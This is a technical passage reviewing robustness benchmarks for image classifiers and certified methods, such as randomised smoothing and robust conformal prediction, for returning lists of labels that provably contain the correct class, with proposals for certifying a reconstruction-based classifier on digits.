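MNIST is no longer the main test of adversarial training. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses colour photographs and a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It also records the lowest accuracy any attack has produced, called the best known robust accuracy. The first two rows below give that figure as of April 2026. The ImageNet row comes from Bunzel and gives the accuracy under AutoAttack.

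| Data set and L∞ radius | Leading network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The leading network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. A slightly shallower version has 316 million parameters, and the CIFAR-100 leader has 267 million. Of the 30 robust ImageNet networks that Bunzel studied, 29 used no extra training data. Robust networks have improved considerably since early ones such as Madry's 2018 network, which has a robust accuracy of 44% in the CIFAR-10 ranking. But according to Bunzel, the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the best recent work.

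The ImageNet figure is probably somewhat too high. MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the operator with an easier approximation when computing gradients then lowered the figure to 73.1%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same kind of attack lowered the robust accuracy of the MeanSparse network in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking by 2.5 points. The LCAE's binarised distance creates a similar difficulty for gradient attacks, and nobody has published an equivalent test of it.

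Some entries lose less clean accuracy by combining networks. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, and has 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a best known robust accuracy of 69.7%.

The LCAE is not in these rankings because Yu and Gao published no lists for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They built a CAE for CIFAR-10 and tested only whether it rejected outliers such as random noise and handwritten digits. It rejected all of them, but rejecting outliers is much easier than finding the right label for an attacked photograph.

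### How much further it can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict the limit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, with poorer images leaving a higher loss.

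The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. That is a billion times the scale of the researchers' largest training run, so the estimate is very rough. It is more certain that, at the present rate of improvement, larger networks and data sets alone will not solve the problem. The researchers expect better training algorithms and network designs to help.

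They also showed people the images that had fooled their best network. In this small study, people's accuracy on attacked images was also about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. For example, people no longer agreed that one altered photograph of a horse showed a horse. It makes little sense to count such an image as a network's error if people misclassify it too.

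If an attacked image of a horse now looks more like a deer, a single label cannot match both the original label and what people see, but the list "deer, horse" includes both answers. The predicted 90% limit therefore applies to single labels, and a short list might exceed it. By how much would depend on whether the original label usually stays near the top of the classifier's ranking for such images, which the study did not measure.

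### Using both methods together

Nothing forces a designer to choose, since Yu and Gao give an adversarial version of the CAE's loss. It differs from the simplified min-max form given earlier, in which the attack raises the whole loss. Let C be the classification loss computed from the block sums, and x̂_y(x) the reconstruction of image x under the right label y. For each training image, Yu and Gao first find the change δ within the radius that makes C(x + δ, y) as large as possible. They then train the network to lower

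C(x + δ, y) + λ( ‖x̂_y(x + δ) − x‖² + ‖x̂_y(x) − x‖² ),

where λ sets the weight of the reconstruction terms.

The middle term is useful for a list because it trains the network to reconstruct the clean image even when the encoder receives the attacked one, which should keep the right label's reconstruction from changing much under attack. But the attack that produces δ uses only the classification loss. It doesn't search for changes that spoil the reconstruction while leaving the block sums as they were, so the network may never learn to resist them.

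A better inner attack would target the list directly by maximising Q, with a smoothed binarising step. Each attack step would then need all ten reconstructions instead of none, so training would be slower but still manageable on MNIST.

To separate the effects of adversarial training, the ranking method and returning a list, a researcher could train the same CAE architecture twice, once with the ordinary loss and once with the adversarial one. Each network can rank the labels by block sum or by reconstruction error, and return either the first label or a list, which gives eight versions to test. A fair comparison requires lists of the same average length and, for each version, an attack designed against its own scores.

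The most informative comparison would be between two kinds of list from the adversarially trained CAE, one of the labels with the highest block sums and one of the labels with the best reconstructions. If both include the right digit equally often, the decoder adds nothing to coverage, and an ordinary adversarially trained network that returns its top three labels could give the same protection. If the reconstruction list includes the right digit clearly more often, reconstruction supplies information that adversarial training does not.

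## Lists with a proven guarantee

Tests with particular attacks can only give an upper bound on the LCAE's robust coverage, whereas a certificate is a proof that holds for every attack within the radius. For a list classifier Γ and an image x with correct label y, it is a proof that

y ∈ Γ(x + δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Certified lists come from two lines of research. One counts a classifier's votes on noisy copies of the image, and the other loosens the threshold of a conformal prediction set. Yu and Gao's work on the LCAE belongs to neither, and they did not prove a guarantee for it.

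A certificate for a list places no limit on wrong labels, so certified coverage, like ordinary coverage, means little without the list size.

### Counting votes on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers change slowly as the image changes. It makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and counts how often the classifier gives each label. Let p_l be the share of noisy copies that would get label l if the number of copies were unlimited. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest share.

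When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the votes cannot change much. An attack of L2 length r can lower a share p to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and raise it to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, with σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 can reduce a share of 84% to 50% at worst. The bound holds for any classifier because it depends only on the noise.

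The leading label, with share p₁, stays ahead of the runner-up, with share p₂, as long as the lowest possible value of the first share exceeds the highest possible value of the second. This gives the certified radius that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues derived in 2019:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

A larger σ means stronger noise, which makes the copies harder to classify and brings p₁ and p₂ closer together. The designer therefore gives up some accuracy on clean images to get larger radii.

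### Keeping a label among the top k

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended this result to a list of the k labels with the most votes. Take the k wrong labels with the largest shares and number them b₁ to b_k from the smallest share to the largest. The right label y stays on the list under every attack shorter than R, where R solves

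Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of (1/t) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{b₁} + … + p_{b_t}) + R/σ).

The left side is the lowest share the right label can fall to. To push that label off the list, the attacker needs k wrong labels to all reach this share at once. The weakest of them must reach it, which is the case t = 1. The two weakest must together have at least twice this share, which is the case t = 2, and so on. The attacker must meet all these conditions, so the hardest one determines the radius.

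Suppose a classifier votes on noisy copies of a 7, with σ = 0.5, and 50% of the votes are for 7, 40% for 9, 6% for 4, 2% for 2 and the rest for other digits. With one label, 7 drops off the list if 9 gets more votes, and the certified radius is 0.25 × (0 + 0.25) = 0.06. With two labels, 7 drops off only if 4 also gets more votes than 7, and the radius is 0.25 × (0 + 1.55) = 0.39. With three, it is 0.51. The second label adds most of the gain because only 9 had nearly as many votes as 7.

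If the shares of 7 and 9 were swapped, the single-label classifier would be wrong before any attack. The two-label list would still include 7 and would be certified to keep it within a radius of 0.33.

The cases with t above 1 matter when several rival labels are equally strong. If 7 has 40% of the votes and 9 and 4 have 30% each, the t = 1 condition gives a radius of 0.068 for a two-label list, no better than for a single label. The t = 2 condition gives 0.089 because it takes into account that the same vote cannot move from 7 to both 9 and 4.

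Jia and colleagues proved that no larger L2 radius is possible with Gaussian noise without further assumptions about the classifier. In practice, the true share of noisy copies that would receive each label is unknown, so they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed bounds on the shares that hold with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies also limits the radius. If every copy gets the same label and σ is 0.5, the certified single-label radius is about 1.9 with 100,000 copies and about 1.2 with 1,000.

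The table gives their certified accuracy, which is the share of test images whose correct label provably stays on the list under any change to the image within an L2 radius of 0.5.

| Data set | Labels on the list | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 45.2% / 58.8% / 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 / 3 / 5 | 46.6% / 57.8% / 62.8% |

On CIFAR-10, two extra labels add 22 points, but two random labels would add about 12. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the classifier's next four labels add 16 points, while four random labels would add only 0.2. The ImageNet result is therefore better evidence that the right label stays near the top of the classifier's ranking. The gain from extra labels shrinks at larger radii on CIFAR-10 but stays about the same on ImageNet.

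These certificates are for L2 attacks. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) derived a top-k certificate for L0 attacks such as JSMA in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*.

If the smoothed classifier instead lists every label with a share above D, the first bound above keeps the right label on the list while

r < σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(D)).

With a share of 50%, D = 10% and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the top-three list. The clean list in the first example would contain only 7 and 9. However, an attack can lengthen a threshold list, whereas a top-three list always has three labels.

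### Images with several correct labels

When an image has several correct labels, an attacker may remove one of them from the list without removing the others. Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, certify how many of the correct labels remain. If L(x) is the set of correct labels, their method finds a number e such that

|L(x) ∩ Γ(x + δ)| ≥ e for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R.

MultiGuard does not identify which e labels remain. If an input has two correct labels, an attacker may be able to remove either one from the list but not both. Checking each label separately would then certify neither, whereas MultiGuard can certify that at least one stays.

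On VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object and an average of 2.5 per image, MultiGuard guaranteed that a list of three labels would include an average of 66.4% of the correct labels at an L2 radius of 0.5. Applying the earlier top-k certificate to each label separately guaranteed 51.6%. MultiGuard also guaranteed that at least 31.3% of the listed labels were correct, compared with 24.3% for the earlier method. For a digit, which has only one correct label, MultiGuard gives the same certificate as the top-k method if the underlying classifier returns one label per noisy copy.

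### Loosening a conformal threshold

Conformal calibration finds a threshold that gives a chosen coverage on clean images. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Gendler and colleagues (2022) showed that L2 attacks break this coverage guarantee and proposed the first smoothed version of conformal calibration to restore it.

The principle behind it and most later methods is the same as in the guarantee for reconstruction distances. Let s(x, l) be a score that is larger when label l fits image x badly, and q the calibrated threshold for 90% coverage. Suppose one can prove that no attack within ε changes any score by more than M. The right label's clean score is at most q with a probability of 90%, and in those cases its attacked score is at most q + M. The list

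Γ_ε(x′) = { l : s(x′, l) ≤ q + M }

therefore contains the right label at least 90% of the time under any allowed attack.

Suppose q is 4 and M is 1, and a clean digit has scores of 3 for the label 7, 3.8 for 9, 4.7 for 4 and more than 6.5 for every other label. The ordinary list is "7, 9", while the robust list is "7, 9, 4". Because the classifier can't detect which images an attacker has altered, it must use the looser threshold for every image, which makes the lists for clean images longer too. An attack can add further wrong labels only if their clean scores are at most q + 2M, which is 6 in this example.

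Shorter robust lists therefore require a smaller M or a better-separated score. Gendler and colleagues averaged the score over noisy copies and applied Φ⁻¹ to the average. The result moves by at most ε/σ, by the same overlap argument as for votes. For scores from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.5 on the average score rises to 0.69 if ε is half of σ, and to 0.84 if ε equals σ.

Their guarantee assumed the exact average, but a program has to estimate it from a limited number of copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, added a correction for this error. The correction makes the lists longer, so they also found two ways to shorten them. One transforms the scores after training, using their ranks on an additional held-out set. The other trains the network to give shorter robust lists.

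A second way to shorten the lists is CAS, the method in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, which uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of just their average. This usually gives a tighter bound. But CAS still needs many noisy copies of the input, and its lists grow considerably with fewer than about 2,000, according to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*.

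Jeary and colleagues (2024) replaced noise with a verifier, a program that computes limits on a network's outputs over all images within the radius. The verifier can run on every new image, or it can run once on every held-out image so that new images need no extra computation. Exact limits are usually infeasible to compute, and the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* reports that the approach could not be applied to ImageNet for this reason.

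### From thousands of noisy copies to one

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the number of copies needed by turning each noisy score into a yes-or-no vote. Their method, BinCP, counts the copies that give a label a good enough score and accepts the label if the share of such copies reaches a minimum p. For an attacked image, the minimum falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). If the clean rule requires 60% of the votes and ε is half of σ, the robust rule requires 40%. The same calculation works for every image, whereas CAS computes a bound for each held-out or new image. About 150 copies are enough for short lists on CIFAR-10.

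Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, went further and used one noisy copy per image. Their method, RCP1, does not bound the scores at all. It calibrates the list for a higher coverage than the designer needs, so that the coverage is still high enough after the worst attack. To promise 90%, it calibrates for

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + ε/σ).

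With σ = 0.5, guaranteeing 90% coverage under attack requires average coverage under random noise of 96.3% for a radius of 0.25, 98.9% for 0.5 and 99.7% for 0.75. The chance of coverage varies between images, but the lower bound on coverage under attack is a convex function of that chance, so the average over images cannot fall below 90%.

A different approach controls the network instead of adding noise. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input, and a network can have this property by design. The 2025 method lip-rcp passes each output of such a network through an S-shaped curve with a temperature T, which sets how steep the curve is. Its steepest slope is 1/(4T), so no attack can change the score by more than

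M = ε / (4T).

With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, for example, M is 0.05. The method needs one pass through the network and no random copies, but it works only for networks with a known and reasonably small Lipschitz constant.

### How long the certified lists are

The table compares these methods at a guaranteed coverage of 90%. All radii are measured in the L2 norm, and each noisy copy counts as one forward pass.

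| Data set | Method | Radius | Average list | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | 0.25 | 3.5 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | 0.5 | 4.4 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.75 | 10 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | 0.75 | 5.4 | 200 |
| ImageNet | CAS | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| ImageNet | lip-rcp | 0.02 | 111 | 1 |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.06 | 14 | 1 |
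| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.25 | 34 | 1 |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.5 | 98 | 1 |

The lists of ten labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet contain every label. RCP1's result at a radius of 0.75 comes from the size of the held-out set. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrated on about 205 images. With that many, RCP1 can guarantee at most 99.5% coverage without listing every label, but it needed 99.7%. More held-out images would probably shorten these lists.

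On ImageNet, RCP1's lists average 34 labels at a radius of 0.25, but 29% of them have five or fewer. At a radius of 0.5, the share with five or fewer falls to 16%. Lip-rcp and RCP1 use different networks, so the gap between their results doesn't show that noise always works better than a Lipschitz bound.

Using one copy makes larger networks practical. For 1,000 ImageNet images, a pipeline with a diffusion model and a vision transformer took 33 seconds with one copy and 71 minutes with 128. However, RCP1's lists vary more between runs because each depends on a single random draw.

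The certified radii are small compared with the attacks in earlier tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an L∞ attack of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than twice the largest radius in the table. On MNIST, an L∞ attack of 0.3 can have an L2 length of up to 8.4. These certificates therefore cannot replace the missing tests of the LCAE under L∞ attacks.

### What the guarantees leave open

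A top-k certificate applies to an individual image, but it guarantees only that a particular label stays on the list. Someone who receives an unknown image can learn that "7" would be listed for every image within the radius, including the unaltered original, but not that "7" is correct. Robust conformal prediction guarantees how often the list contains the correct label, but only on average over all images.

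Random sampling can also make a guarantee fail. Each certificate from Jia and colleagues has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky set of noisy copies. RCP1 avoids this error because it doesn't estimate shares, but its coverage under attack is an average over random noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee, so the program must draw new noise after it receives the image. A Lipschitz bound avoids both problems because it uses no noise.

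All the methods in the table assume that the held-out images are clean, though CAS also has a version that defends against attackers who tamper with them. More recent work on this threat includes an ensemble conformal predictor by Yang and colleagues (2026). *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites it as having guarantees against data poisoning.

None of these coverage guarantees prevents attacks that lengthen the list, such as OPSA (*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*). A designer who needs short lists would also have to prove a bound on the number of wrong labels an attack could add. The q + 2M limit on clean scores makes such a bound possible.

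The designer can also leave the list as it is and certify how far its coverage might fall. The lip-rcp paper does this with a second held-out set. For each image, the method checks whether the correct label's score would stay below the original threshold after rising by M. The share of images that pass, minus an allowance for chance, is a lower bound on coverage under attack. The bound holds for all radii at once, except with a small probability that the designer chooses. The method suits a hand-picked threshold like the LCAE's, provided the score has a known Lipschitz constant.

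The second held-out set is essential. Gendler and colleagues tried to prove a similar bound using only the calibration images, and the lip-rcp paper identifies a mistake in their proof that resembles overfitting. The CAS paper contains the same mistake. The mistake affects the bound for ordinary lists under attack but not the principle of loosening the threshold.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) is one of two papers from that year that change the guarantee. It concerns network traffic, where an attacker controls only some of the features. If the score uses only what the attack leaves unchanged, the attack cannot affect the list, and the coverage guarantee is exact. Image attackers can usually change every pixel, so such a score would be hard to find for images of digits.

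The other paper, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), relaxes the guarantee to save computation. It replaces most of the noisy copies with a quick test that may wrongly approve an attacked prediction for at most 5% of images on average. On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.14, the quick test certified 56% of predictions with 51 passes per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000. The test certifies single labels, but the same trade-off would make sense for a list whose guarantee already holds only on average.

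### One certified label or several

Designers can also train a network so that its single answer is easier to certify. There are three common approaches.

Interval bounds suit L∞ attacks. The program starts with the range of values each pixel could have and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the final scores. Training then improves the worst case within those ranges. A single label is certified if its lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score. A list of k labels is certified to contain the right label if fewer than k wrong labels can score above the right label's lowest possible score. If the right label's score lies between 4 and 7 and only one wrong label can exceed 4, a list of two is certified even though a single label is not.

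Lipschitz networks give a similar guarantee in L2 with one forward pass. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 35.0% at a radius of 0.14 for a network certified in one pass, compared with 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 passes. The two networks have different architectures, so the method accounts for only part of the gap.

The third approach keeps randomised smoothing but uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The classifier then needs no special training on noisy images, so it can be a large, accurate network.

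The table compares single labels and lists on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5. The diffusion classifier is the one Chen and colleagues certified in 2024.

| Method | Labels returned | Right label provably kept |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed network (2019) | 1 | 45.2% |
| Same network | 3 | 67.2% |
| Smoothed diffusion classifier (2024) | 1 | 70.7% |
| BinCP, 200 copies (2025) | 4.4 on average | at least 90% |

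Allowing two extra labels gained 22 points with the same network, but a better model gained more without any. With enough computation, it is therefore better to improve the classifier before lengthening the list. Among the results here, only lists have a guarantee of 90%, but those lists average 4.4 of the ten labels, and a random list of that size would contain the correct label 44% of the time. The two improvements can be combined, because the top-k formula also applies to the diffusion classifier's votes.

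### Certifying a reconstruction score

For a single label, Schott and colleagues have already certified reconstruction distances found by an exact search, and Chen and colleagues have certified denoising errors. The CAE is harder because its encoder estimates the code. But if the encoder and decoder both have known Lipschitz constants, with a product of K, the triangle inequality limits the change in each label's L2 reconstruction error to

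M = (1 + K) · ε.

The 1 accounts for the change in the image, and K for the change in its reconstruction. If both halves are 1-Lipschitz, M is 2ε. Setting nine of the code's ten blocks to zero does not increase distances, so it does not affect the bound.

Suppose 90% of held-out digits have an error of at most 2 under the right label, and ε is 0.5. A threshold of 3 then guarantees 90% coverage under attack, and no attack can add a wrong label whose clean error is above 4. It is unclear whether a Lipschitz autoencoder would reconstruct digits well enough, because poor reconstructions of the right label would raise the threshold and let in more wrong labels.

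This approach does not work for the LCAE's actual score. Binarising makes the error jump when a pixel crosses the brightness cut-off, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Dividing by a very small error can also magnify any change. A designer who wanted this certificate would have to drop the binarising and the division, and use an absolute threshold on the pixel error.

Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty because it treats the whole LCAE as a black box. A smoothed version could run the LCAE on many noisy copies of a digit and return every label that appears on more than half of the resulting lists. If the right label appears on a share p of those lists, it provably stays on the new list up to an L2 radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is 1.16 when p = 99% and σ = 0.5. If the original lists average N labels, the new list has fewer than 2N, because each of its labels must appear on more than half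 of them.

BinCP could calibrate the same procedure to a chosen coverage, since it works with any score, even an unbounded one. With 150 copies, each digit would need 150 encoder passes and 1,500 decoder passes, which is manageable for networks as small as Yu and Gao's.

The main obstacle is the noise. With σ = 0.5, it changes each pixel by 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the LCAE would have to reconstruct the digit from the noisy image. Jia and colleagues built their smoothed classifiers from networks trained on noisy images, and the CAE would probably need the same training. A first experiment could be to retrain it at several noise levels and measure how often the list contains the right digit and how many wrong digits it includes.
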